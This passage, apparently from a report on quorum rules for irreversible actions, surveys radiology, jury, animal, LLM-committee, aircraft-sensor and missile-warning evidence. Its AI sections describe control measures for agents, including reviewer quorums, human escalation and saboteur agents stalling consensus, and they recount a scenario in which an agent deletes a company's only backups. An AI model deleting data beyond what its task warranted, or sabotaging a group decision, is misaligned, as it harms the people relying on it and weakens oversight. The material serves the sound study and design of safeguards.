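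All three rules found more cancers and recalled fewer healthy patients than the average radiologist. On average, they also beat the best radiologist in the group. Overall accuracy was highest for the weighted quorum, then the plain quorum, then the majority rule, but the weights added only a little. The plain quorum and the majority rule could hardly have differed much either, because they required the same number of votes in a group of nine. The radiologists' average rates were h = 0.762 and f = 0.336, which puts the midpoint at about 55%, or five votes out of nine.

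The gains levelled off at about nine radiologists, partly because their errors were not independent. The calculation for groups of five in the last row of the table makes this clear by showing what a simple majority would achieve if radiologists with the same average rates erred independently.

| Who decides | Cancer patients recalled | Healthy patients recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 76% | 34% |
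| Five, with a quorum chosen to find more cancers | 86% | about 34% |
| Five, with a quorum chosen to reduce false alarms | about 76% | 23% |
| Five independent radiologists, majority rule (calculated) | 91% | 21% |

The independent group would do better on both measures than either group in the experiment. It would also keep improving beyond nine members, whereas the actual radiologists gained very little from the extra readings. By majority vote, an independent group of nine would recall 15% of healthy patients and a group of 15 would recall 9%.

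The images themselves are a likely source of the shared errors. UC Santa Barbara's *Wisdom of the Crowds & Group Decisions* notes that most studies of group perception use artificial tasks in which the only noise arises inside each observer's brain. A medical image can be misleading, and adding more observers can't correct that.

Even the stricter group's recall is modest evidence. It multiplies the odds of cancer by 3.4, compared with 2.3 for a single radiologist's recall. That may well be enough to justify more tests, which can correct a false alarm, but an operation would need much stronger evidence.

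To save the radiologists' time, Wolf and colleagues suggest having two of them read each mammogram and adding others only if the two disagree. The weakness of this simple sequential rule is that an image misleading enough to fool both of the first two readers would never reach a third.

### Laboratory juries

Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted that a unanimity rule would lead jurors to vote against their own evidence, and that juries would convict more innocent people as a result. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested both predictions in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They varied group size (three or six), the voting rule (majority or unanimity), and whether members could deliberate before voting.

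The task replaced the trial with two jars, one representing guilt and the other innocence. Seven out of ten balls were red in one jar and blue in the other. Each participant privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, and its color indicated the correct jar 70% of the time. The group then voted on which jar it was, and each member earned about 50 cents if the group was right.

The prediction about individuals was fairly accurate. When the two errors are weighted equally, participants who draw an "innocent" ball should, under the jury equation, still vote to convict 31% of the time in a group of three and 65% in a group of six. Without deliberation, they did so about 36% and 48% of the time. People clearly adjusted their votes to the rule, but in the larger group they adjusted less than predicted.

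Contrary to the prediction about verdicts, juries in the experiment convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. A calculation for six-person juries shows how this can happen when jurors vote strategically moderately less often than predicted.

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Six votes needed, strategic voting as predicted (65%) | 19% | 52% |
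| Six votes needed, strategic voting as measured (48%) | 6.6% | 36% |
| Four votes needed, honest voting | 7.0% | 74% |

The comparison reverses when participants with an "innocent" ball vote to convict less than 49% of the time, and the measured rate is just below that. Random mistakes also contribute to this reversal, because under unanimity one stray vote to acquit prevents a conviction, whether the defendant is innocent or guilty. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the verdicts with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, make them less often when they would reduce their payoff more, and allow for the mistakes of others.

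Later experiments support the finding about individuals. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a higher standard of proof, and reports that strategic voting occurs, but generally less than predicted. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, still found strategic voting when participants, like real jurors, weren't told how reliable their information was.

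The verdicts are only partly reassuring for an irreversible action. Unanimity protected the innocent because people followed the strategic logic imperfectly, and agents that followed it exactly would lose that protection. The table also shows a drawback, since the measured behaviour convicts only about half as many guilty defendants as honest voting under the four-vote rule.

### Ants and honeybees choosing a home

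The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* lives in small crevices, and when its nest breaks up, scouts search for another. A scout that finds a suitable site leads nestmates there one at a time, and each inspects it. Once the site holds enough ants (a quorum), the scout switches from leading nestmates to carrying them, which is about three times as fast. In *Quorum sensing by encounter rates in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* (2005), Stephen Pratt found that scouts sense the quorum by how often they meet other ants inside the site.

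Ant scouts wait longer before recruiting to a poor site, so a good one usually fills first. This resembles the rule in which a group adopts the first option to gain k supporters, although the ants' quorum isn't a sharp cutoff. According to *Quorum decision making facilitates information transfer in fish shoals*, an ant becomes more likely to carry others to the new nest as the population there grows. This widens any early difference between two sites, usually in favour of the better one.

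The ants lower their quorum when delay is dangerous. Nigel Franks and colleagues, in *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making* (2003), found that colonies exposed to wind chose a nest faster than colonies in calm conditions, used lower quorums and were worse at picking the better nest. The colonies had discovered all the available sites before they began to move, so the mistakes came from judging the sites poorly, not from failing to find them. The theory of waiting also predicts lower quorums when delay becomes more harmful.

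Honeybees face a similar choice when a queen and thousands of workers leave the hive and hang in a cluster while scouts look for a cavity. Scouts advertise sites by dancing and eventually make a piping sound that tells the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. To find out what triggers the piping, Thomas Seeley and Kirk Visscher watched four swarms choose between two nest boxes (*Choosing a home*, 2003).

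Seeley and Visscher found that scouts consistently began piping after 10 to 15 or more bees had gathered at one of the boxes. It was neither necessary nor sufficient for all the dancers to be advertising the same site. A swarm has several hundred scouts, so 10 to 15 is a small share of them, and some may still be dancing for another site when the preparations start.

A move is more final for bees than for rock ants. An ant colony can move again, and rock ants will leave an intact nest for a better one, so a bad choice wastes time and exposes them to danger. A swarm of bees can still change its decision while it is warming up, and swarms have returned to their cluster after taking off. But once bees have built combs and stored honey, they must leave the combs behind if they move, and a colony that starts again late in the season may not survive the winter. In both species, the quorum starts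 a process that takes time, during which other animals can still respond to a mistake. The nine archive agents have no such interval once they send the command to destroy the keys.

*Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* finds that collective choice is more accurate on average than independent choice, but cites house-hunting ants as one of the exceptions.

Animal studies don't give a typical number that designers could use. *Decision-making process during collective movement initiation in golden snub-nosed monkeys (Rhinopithecus roxellana)* gives the quorum needed for a group to set off as five followers in chacma baboons and three in Verreaux's sifaka, a lemur. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* reports that animals often respond to the proportion of the group that has joined rather than the number.

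### What an archive owner could not copy

Setting a quorum as the radiology researchers did requires cases with known answers. They could estimate h and f because they knew which patients in the set had cancer, but the archive has too few break-ins to do this. These experiments also can't show how people would vote if one mistake would cause permanent damage, because the losses were small or correctable. A participant with the wrong jar lost less than a dollar, and no patient's treatment depended on the simulated groups of radiologists.

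The experimenters also tried to keep judgements separate. Each jury member received an independent draw, and the radiologists read the mammograms alone before a computer grouped their judgements. But animals in the wild, and AI agents on one network, often rely on the same cues as the rest of their group. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) uses models to show that a small group can be more accurate than a large one when some cues mislead many members together. A large group reliably follows the shared cue, even when it is wrong, while chance differences between members sometimes lead a small group to follow other evidence.

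*Quorum responses and consensus decision making* lists three possible benefits of consensus for animals: accuracy, speed and keeping the group together. A swarm has only one queen, so its members may do better to fly together to the second-best cavity than to split between two good ones. The archive's agents gain nothing from agreement itself, so even if a quorum of 10 to 15 bees works well for a swarm, it is no guide to how many alarms it should take to destroy the keys.

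## Experiments with AI models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions with known answers, and repeat them as often as they like, so they can measure shared errors much more precisely than in studies of radiologists or fish.

### How often models err together

Li and Hai asked 28 models to approve or reject 1,557 items, each in a single word. The items were 400 claims to check against evidence, 400 solutions to math problems, 357 short programs, and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Twenty of the models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The other eight were leading models that the researchers used through online services, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model voted on every item four times, once with randomness switched off and three times with it on, for a total of 174,384 votes.

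Asking the same model more than once barely improved the decisions. Repeated votes by one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00. Taking the majority of three votes reduced the average loss by 0.001, on a scale where approving nothing has a loss of 1.

Different models did better but were far from independent. Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.58 on items they should have approved and 0.60 on items they should have rejected. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their correlation is 0.6, the one-factor model gives about a 50% chance that one is wrong when the other is.

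Some pairs were much better than others, with the middle 90% of the estimates running from 0.24 to 0.85. If every model is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of infinitely many models would still make 21% as many errors as a single model at the low end of that range, and 90% as many at the high end. An owner may therefore gain more by finding models that fail on different cases than by adding models.

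Li and Hai's results for larger committees support the same conclusion. When they enlarged randomly chosen committees from three models to 25, the loss fell only from 0.245 to 0.194 in fact checking and from 0.527 to 0.458 in code review. In mathematics, where many small models did little better than guessing, the loss rose from 0.895 to 0.921.

These models had to answer immediately, so Li and Hai repeated the test with step-by-step reasoning for the eight leading models and 11 of the open-weight ones. On items that the models should have rejected, the correlation between the same pairs of open-weight models fell by 0.19 in fact checking and 0.11 on the misconception questions. The changes in mathematics and code review were too uncertain to tell apart from zero. The leading models showed no clear change, and their correlation on the misconception questions stayed close to 0.8.

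In a smaller fact-checking test with five models, reasoning also lowered the correlation between repeated votes by the same model from 1.00 to 0.80. The correlation between votes by different models that reasoned was 0.38. Even 0.38 is too high for the archive, where a correlation of 0.2 makes nine alarms too weak to justify a shutdown.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The study attributes the result to shared errors, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Unequal ability probably also contributed, since an equal vote lets 14 weaker models overrule the best one. Weighting the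 votes would help with unequal ability, but only if the owner knew beforehand which model to trust.

### What weighing the costs gained

Li and Hai next tested whether such measurements help set a quorum. They estimated each model's rates and correlations from the odd-numbered items, used them to choose a quorum for each committee, and scored those quorums on the even-numbered items. They did this for five values of R, from 1/4 to 4. The table gives the average loss for committees of three to nine members, on a scale where approving nothing has a loss of 100. The first row is a calculation for comparison.

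| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Ignore the votes, and approve everything or nothing, whichever costs less | 75 |
| Majority | 60.25 |
| Best quorum for the costs, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Best quorum for the costs and the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Weighing the costs reduced the loss by 7.75 units, and allowing for correlation reduced it by another 1.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33). About 82% of the improvement therefore came from replacing majority rule with a quorum suited to the costs, which requires only R and each model's own h and f. For an owner who uses majority rule by default, this is the first change to make. The committee also needs different models, because choosing the quorum well cut the loss by 20% in committees that mixed models but by only 2% in committees made of repeated votes by one model.

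These proportions don't carry over to an irreversible action, because Li and Hai's largest R was 4 and the archive's is 99,900. Suppose the nine archive agents had a latent correlation of 0.6, but the owner chose the eight-of-nine rule assuming they were independent. Under the one-factor model, the agents would destroy the keys on about 1.2% of quiet nights, instead of one in 12 million. This would cause about 1,200 units of harm per 1,000 nights, compared with 1 for never acting. Misjudging R by a factor of ten would leave the quorum at eight, so ignoring correlation would be a far worse mistake for the archive.

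Li and Hai's predictions accounted for 96.7% of the variation in loss on the held-out items when correlation was included, compared with 84.0% when independence was assumed. But when R is close to 1, the loss depends mostly on common voting patterns. An irreversible action depends on very rare ones, such as eight false alarms out of nine, and a few hundred items are too few to test whether the model predicts those correctly.

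### Why measures of similarity disagree

The 87% for Colombian law and the 0.6 from Li and Hai measure different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of measure as the Colombian study, on a much larger scale. It covered multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on the first leaderboard (12.7% expected by chance) and 60% on the second (a third expected by chance).

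This measure shows how errors cluster on one wrong answer, which matters when several answers compete for votes, but not how often two models are wrong on the same question. It is useless for a question with only two answers, because two models that are both wrong always agree. The owner of the archive therefore needs a measure like Li and Hai's, which compares how often models err together to how often they would do so by chance.

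The percentage of items on which two models agree is also a misleading measure of whether they make the same mistakes. Two models that each approve 95% of good items must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never make the same mistake. Li and Hai show that adjusting for chance agreement doesn't fully solve this, because the same adjusted score can correspond to very different latent correlations when models approve at different rates.

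Two studies disagree about whether models from the same family make more similar errors, and the choice of measure may explain why. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family after allowing for ability and task. In their raw figures, models from the same family were slightly less correlated than models from different ones. Perhaps related models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer but no more likely to fail on the same questions, although the two studies also used different models and questions. Either way, using models from several companies doesn't ensure independence. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

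*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026) compared the written reasoning of three copies of one model on 100 school mathematics problems. Each copy had a different role: a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier or a concise expert. A separate program turned each copy's reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity between the copies was 0.888, where 1 is the maximum. By a related measure, the three copies provided about 2.17 copies' worth of variety.

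This suggests that role instructions change the wording more than the reasoning, but the comparison doesn't measure errors. Agents that solve the same problem will write about the same numbers and objects, so, as Patel notes, the measured similarity partly reflects a shared topic rather than shared reasoning. The result also depends on the comparison program, and a different one gave a similarity of 0.908. An owner can use such a test to spot near-duplicates with little computation, but can't use it to set a quorum.

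### Whether the agents can agree at all

Some systems also rely on agents to reach a joint decision by talking. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with a game that should be easy. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, the agents saw one another's proposals and reasons, made new proposals, and voted on whether to stop. They succeeded if at least two thirds voted to stop while everyone held the same number, and that number was one of the original proposals. If they had not stopped after 50 rounds, the game counted as a failure.

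In 600 games without saboteurs, the agents succeeded 41.6% of the time. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Of the two models tested, the larger, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Warning the agents that saboteurs might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents, and report that even one made the success rate collapse. This happened even though the game's rules made the saboteur send everyone the same message, which ruled out the conflicting messages that make Byzantine faults so hard to handle. The groups usually ran out of time, and rarely settled on an invalid number.

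If time runs out, an archive's keys survive, which is usually the less harmful mistake. But this also means that an intruder who controls one agent could probably prevent a shutdown.

Ordinary software can avoid most of this. Agents that all adopted the lowest original number would succeed every time, in one round, if there were no saboteurs. A Byzantine protocol can still get the other eight agents to the same decision when one of nine is faulty. This is another reason to ask language models only for their readings and have a conventional program count them.

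### Acting or asking a person

A system can also pass a case to a person instead of deciding it. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models that debated multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, health and mathematics. After four rounds, all three agreed on 4,020 of 4,158 test questions, but 586 of those answers were wrong.

Agreement from the start was much more reliable than agreement after a dispute. The models ended with a unanimous wrong answer on 24% of the 1,963 questions where they initially disagreed, compared with 5% of the 2,195 where they agreed from the start. The disputed questions were probably harder, so the debate may not have caused the whole difference. Still, initial disagreement is a useful warning, and a system that records only the final vote loses it.

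Wang and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide when a group of AI agents should ask a person for help. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer, and the system averages these probabilities and keeps the answers whose average exceeds a cutoff. The researchers set the cutoff using questions with known answers, so that the right answer stays on the list at least 95% of the time. The system acts on the answer if only one remains and sends the list to a person if several do.

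When applied after the last round, the method flagged 81.9% of unanimous wrong answers, but also 31.9% of unanimous right ones. The table shows the effect.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unanimous answers | 3,434 | 586 | 14.6% |
| Unanimous answers the method did not flag | about 2,339 | about 106 | 4.3% |

Passing the test therefore multiplies the odds that a unanimous answer is right by about 3.8, from 5.9:1 to 22:1. This is useful, but the archive's owner needs odds of at least 100:1 before destroying the keys.

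*Why Consensus Is Not Correctness in Multi-Agent AI*, an essay about this work, describes the 81.9% as errors "intercepted before automated action". Wang and colleagues present the figure more carefully, as a calculation made afterwards from the last round. A system that acts as soon as one answer remains might already have acted on some of those questions in an earlier round.

In a separate test, that kind of system acted without a person on about 63% of all questions, ranging from 98.2% in mathematics to 6.2% in law. In law, the final cutoff was 0.3%, so the method kept an average of 6.9 of the ten possible answers and sent nearly every question to a person. Accuracy on questions settled before the last round ranged from 90.0% to 96.8% across subjects, compared with 67.9% to 94.9% for acting as soon as the models agreed. In mathematics, where the method sent few questions to a person, it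 was no more accurate than acting on simple agreement.

A much simpler rule, asking for help whenever the leading answer's average probability was below 95%, did nearly as well. It flagged 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking agents how sure they are, which a vote count leaves out. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee about how often the right answer stays on the list, provided that new cases resemble the old ones.

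That guarantee is hard to use for a rare and irreversible decision. To ensure that the right answer is missing from the list at most once in 100,000 cases, the method needs at least 99,999 past cases with known answers. With fewer, it keeps every possible answer on the list and sends every case to a person. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a system that never reported a break-in would satisfy it, just as it would score well on a single accuracy figure.

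### A quorum that rises with irreversibility

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a system that requires more agreement for more dangerous actions. In one example, an AI agent has to free disk space. It finds a folder of backups named "active", assumes the backups are still in progress, and deletes them. They were the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent had permission to delete files and the command was correct, so ordinary access controls would have allowed the deletion.

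Under Semantic Quorum Assurance, the agent can only propose the deletion, with a record of the evidence it used. The system scores the proposal by the highest of three risks: how much the action could affect with the privileges it needs, how irreversible it is, and how sensitive the data are. Missing evidence raises the score. Deleting files gets the highest mark for irreversibility, while a harmless settings change gets zero.

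With a higher score, a proposal needs more weighted approval from the AI reviewers, and their past errors must be less correlated. The tests used panels of two, four or seven reviewers. A reviewer with a critical role, such as protecting backups, can veto a proposal. The reviewers cannot make changes themselves, because a separate program checks their signed votes and carries out what they approve.

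He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 invented scenarios, not on live systems. They used 100 scenarios for tuning and reported results for another 250 safe and 120 unsafe ones, each run five times. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of an approval, which is the share of safe changes approved divided by the share of unsafe ones approved.

| Who approves the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes approved | Likelihood ratio |
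|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no AI | 34.7% | 97.9% | 2.8 |
| One AI agent checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 91.3% | 4.9 |
| A quorum of one model | 21.0% | 93.2% | 4.4 |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 96.9% | about 320 |
| The same, if errors were fully correlated (simulated) | 8.4% | 95.9% | 11 |

The quorum of one model was no better than the single agent, which fits Li and Hai's finding about repeated votes. The full system was far better, but mixing models may not be the only reason. The one-model quorum used only a compact, fast model, while the full system could also use two leading ones.

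The roles also made a large difference. When He and Yu gave all reviewers a generic role, the share of unsafe changes approved rose from 0.3% to 14.8%. This seems to conflict with Patel's finding that roles barely change the reasoning. The results may differ because He and Yu's roles direct each reviewer to particular risks and data, such as whether a backup is the last one, while Patel's mainly change the style of working.

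Even a likelihood ratio of 320 may not be enough. The test contained 120 unsafe proposals for every 250 safe ones. If approving an unsafe deletion did 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, R would be 1,000 × 120/250 = 480. The system's danger score can't be used for this comparison because it leaves out how often agents propose unsafe changes.

The likelihood ratio is also uncertain. A system that rejected all 120 unsafe scenarios could still have a true error rate of up to 2.5%, at 95% confidence, which would give an approval a likelihood ratio of only about 39.

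### Known answers, harmless mistakes and short-lived models

Every experiment here needed questions with known answers. Without them, an owner could ask a strong model to mark the others' work, but Kim and colleagues found that this hides shared errors. The judge marked other models' mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. An owner who measured false alarm rates this way would probably underestimate f, the input that affects the quorum most.

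None of the agents' decisions had lasting consequences, and the deletions in He and Yu's scenarios were fictional. The benchmark questions were also fixed in advance, whereas real intruders would study the agents and look for inputs that mislead most of them at once. Error rates may therefore be higher for an archive that somebody is trying to rob than in these tests.

Models also change quickly, and Berdoz et al. and Patel tested small ones that are much weaker than the best now available. The larger model in the number game was four times as successful as the smaller one, so current models may well agree more easily. Their errors are less likely to have become more independent. Kim et al. found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers, even when they came from different companies, and the leading models in Li and Hai's tests remained highly correlated when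 they reasoned step by step.

Repeating the tests whenever a model changes, as He and Yu advise, can be hard because a provider can change a model without changing its name. An archive owner who rents agents through an online service should use a fixed model version if the provider allows it, and otherwise test on a regular schedule.

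## Deployed systems: aircraft, industrial plants and missile warning

Aircraft, chemical plants and missile warning systems compare several sensors before they act, and people can die if the comparison goes wrong. Accident reports and government records show how these comparisons have worked in practice.

### How an airliner compares three sensors

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle, and on many airliners a computer pushes the nose down when the measurement is too high. Pilots can usually recover from a needless push if they have enough height, but near the ground the push may be irreversible.

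The Airbus A330 has three of these sensors, each connected to its own data unit. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on an A330 accident, explains that the flight computers compared the readings 25 times a second. If one reading differed from the middle reading by more than a set amount for more than a second, the computers ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.

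For most measurements, the computers then used the middle of the three readings. This amounts to a 2-of-3 rule, because the middle reading can exceed a limit only if at least two of the readings do.

Angle of attack was an exception. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong by about the same amount, which makes the middle value wrong too. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2. But one bad reading can distort an average, so Airbus added a filter. Whenever sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.

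### One faulty unit on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, among correct ones. Some spikes put the angle of attack at 50.6° when the actual angle was about 2°. No spike lasted the full second needed for the computers to reject the unit.

The filter could handle a single spike, but when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted the next average without comparing the sensors again. A second spike at that moment would therefore enter the calculation. Airbus reproduced the accident in a simulation with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The average jumped to 26°, and the computers pushed the nose down.

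The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later, more spikes caused a second, milder dive.

The design was meant to tolerate one faulty sensor, but with this timing one was enough to make it act wrongly. Airbus first told crews how to switch off a unit that showed signs of the fault. When the fault appeared on another Qantas flight that December, the pilots had the new instructions and switched off the relevant part of the unit within 28 seconds. Airbus then rewrote the software, removing the 1.2-second hold and adding a check that rejects a unit if its readings keep jumping.

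While developing the A330, Airbus had also considered that two sensors might go wrong together by similar amounts, which would make the computers reject the correct one. According to the ATSB, Airbus judged such a double failure "extremely improbable". Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two sensors failed together on a smaller Airbus.

### Two frozen sensors against a working one

In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011) draw on their work at the BEA, the French investigation agency, to describe the accident involving XL Airways Germany flight 888T. It was a check flight from Perpignan, France, before the airline returned a leased A320 to its owner. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the cruise, fixing both at the same angle.

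The pilots later slowed down at about 4,000 feet to check that the automatic stall protection worked. They did not know about the ice, and waited for the computers to push the nose down. The computers did not do so because the two frozen sensors still showed the angle from the cruise.

The third sensor was working, but it couldn't activate the protection. Germany's accident investigators, BFU (2015), explain that computers in this family of aircraft use only sensors 1 and 2 unless the comparison rejects one of them. The two frozen sensors agreed, so they outvoted the working one. The threshold was again two out of three, but the same rinse had caused both sensors to fail.

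The stall warning had a lower threshold, since the third sensor alone could trigger it. When it sounded, the captain increased thrust and lowered the nose. But the automatic trim had already moved part of the tail to its full nose-up position, and he could not counter the combined effect of the trim and the thrust. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

The BEA made recommendations about check flights, equipment testing, changes between flight-control modes and stall recovery, but none about the vote between the sensors. In November 2014 the same combination occurred on an A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. Sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5°.

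This time the protection acted when it shouldn't have. It intervenes at a lower angle as the aircraft goes faster. Once that angle had dropped to 4.2°, the frozen readings exceeded it, and the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. During the descent, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one that worked.

The captain levelled off about 4,000 feet lower, but had to keep pulling back on his control stick. Technicians on the ground worked out from the readings that two of the three sensors had probably frozen. Nearly an hour after the dive, the crew followed their advice and switched off one of the affected units. This disabled the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

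A month later, European regulators issued an emergency directive requiring a procedure that Airbus had just published. If the protection activates wrongly, pilots must switch off two of the three units, which lets them override a mistaken majority. The frozen sensors' readings were also a clue to the fault, because they stayed constant for an hour and a half while the aircraft turned, dived and changed speed.

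### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that automatically lowered the nose when the angle of attack was too high. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so its threshold was one sensor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators, who listed this reliance on a single sensor among nine factors that contributed to the first MAX accident.

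On Lion Air 610, in October 2018, the sensor was misaligned and showed too high an angle. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it, and MCAS pushed it down again. The pilots could reverse each push, but MCAS kept acting on the same false reading, as though each repetition were new evidence. The crash killed all 189 people on board (Bellamy, 2019). Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading set off MCAS. That crash killed 157 people (Albright, 2019).

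Boeing in effect relied on the pilots as the second check. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer and did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

Arkansas Online (2019) quotes Boeing's promise that software changes would prevent these conditions from ever recurring. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It also acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. The threshold is now two out of two, so one bad sensor can disable MCAS but can't trigger it. This is a sensible trade-off because pilots can fly safely without MCAS, but it would be a poor one for a safety system that has to work every time.

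### Voting in industrial plants

Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems of that kind. If the pressure in a vessel rises too high, sensors trigger an automatic shutdown. A needless shutdown wastes production and may strain equipment, but the plant can start again. Failing to shut down when necessary can cause an explosion. A plant's owner therefore usually wants a low quorum, unlike the archive's owner, who needs a high one.

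Suppose each sensor misses a dangerous pressure 1% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when the pressure is safe. If the sensors' errors are independent, the usual voting rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Missed shutdowns | Spurious shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| 1-of-2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2-of-2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Adding a second sensor makes one kind of error a hundred times rarer but the other almost twice as common. With a third sensor, the 2-of-3 rule makes both errors about 33 times rarer than with one sensor, which is why it is popular in plants where both errors are expensive. Technicians can also remove one sensor for repair without shutting down the plant, but they must then choose between the 1-of-2 and 2-of-2 rules for the remaining two.

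These figures leave out common causes of failure, such as a blocked pipe that feeds all three sensors or a technician who sets them all wrongly. Engineers often account for these causes with a beta factor (β), the share of failures that affect every sensor at once. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses this method.

Suppose each sensor averages one dangerous failure per million hours and β is 10%. Each sensor then averages 0.9 independent failures per million hours, and there are 0.1 shared failures per million hours. Suppose also that the failures are silent, so nobody notices them until technicians test all the sensors, once a year (every 8,760 hours).

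Start with the independent failures. If λ is their hourly rate, the chance that a particular sensor has failed by t hours after a test is about λt. A 2-of-3 system stops working once two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this is about 3(λt)². Over a year of T hours, the average of t² is T²/3, which gives an average chance of

(λT)² = (0.9 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760)² = 0.000062.

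A shared failure needs to happen only once. On average, half a year has passed since the last test, so the chance that one is present is

0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.00044.

The shared term is seven times the independent one, although only a tenth of all failures are shared. With both terms included, the system would miss about one dangerous event in 2,000. If all the failures were independent, it would miss only one in 13,000.

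Better sensors would increase the imbalance. If every kind of failure became ten times rarer, the independent term would fall a hundredfold and the shared term only tenfold, so the shared term would be 70 times as large as the independent one. The choice of voting rule also matters less than it appears to in the table. A 1-of-2 system would have an average failure probability of 0.00046 and a 2-of-3 system 0.00050, because the same shared failures account for most of both figures.

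Reducing β helps much more. Using sensors of different types, in different places and with different maintenance crews, might cut β to 1%, which would make the 2-of-3 system fail about a quarter as often. But shared failures are rare, so engineers usually estimate β from a checklist of design features instead of counting failures. This makes β the least certain input to the calculation, and the largest term depends on it.

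### Two kinds of sensor for missile warning

Missile warning also relies on sensors that fail in different ways. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators after a series of false alarms, describes the American system. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detect the missile several minutes later. The military calls this dual phenomenology, because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects. Sunlight can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but it doesn't produce the radar echo of an approaching object.

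Requiring both satellites and radars to detect an attack protects very strongly against coincidental false alarms. If each system gave one convincing false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes, and the alarms were independent, they would overlap about once in 26,000 years.

Dual phenomenology works like a 2-of-2 rule, except that people make the decision. In 1980, officers at four command posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and the Strategic Air Command, held a conference whenever a report needed checking. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a second conference brought in more senior officers. A third conference would have brought in the president.

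Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four cases went to the second stage, and none had ever reached the third. One of the four was a real launch of Soviet missiles in a training exercise, and another came from a radar that had picked up a falling rocket body. The other two were the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980.

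Soviet land-based missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and those from submarines much less. Waiting for the radars would have used up part of this time, but the United States might still have been able to retaliate, because missiles on its submarines could survive a first strike. The Soviet Union also had such submarines, so waiting for more evidence was less risky for both countries.

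### November 1979: a test in the live system

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a mass missile attack because someone had accidentally fed simulated data into the live warning system. The false attack looked realistic, as the simulation was designed to.

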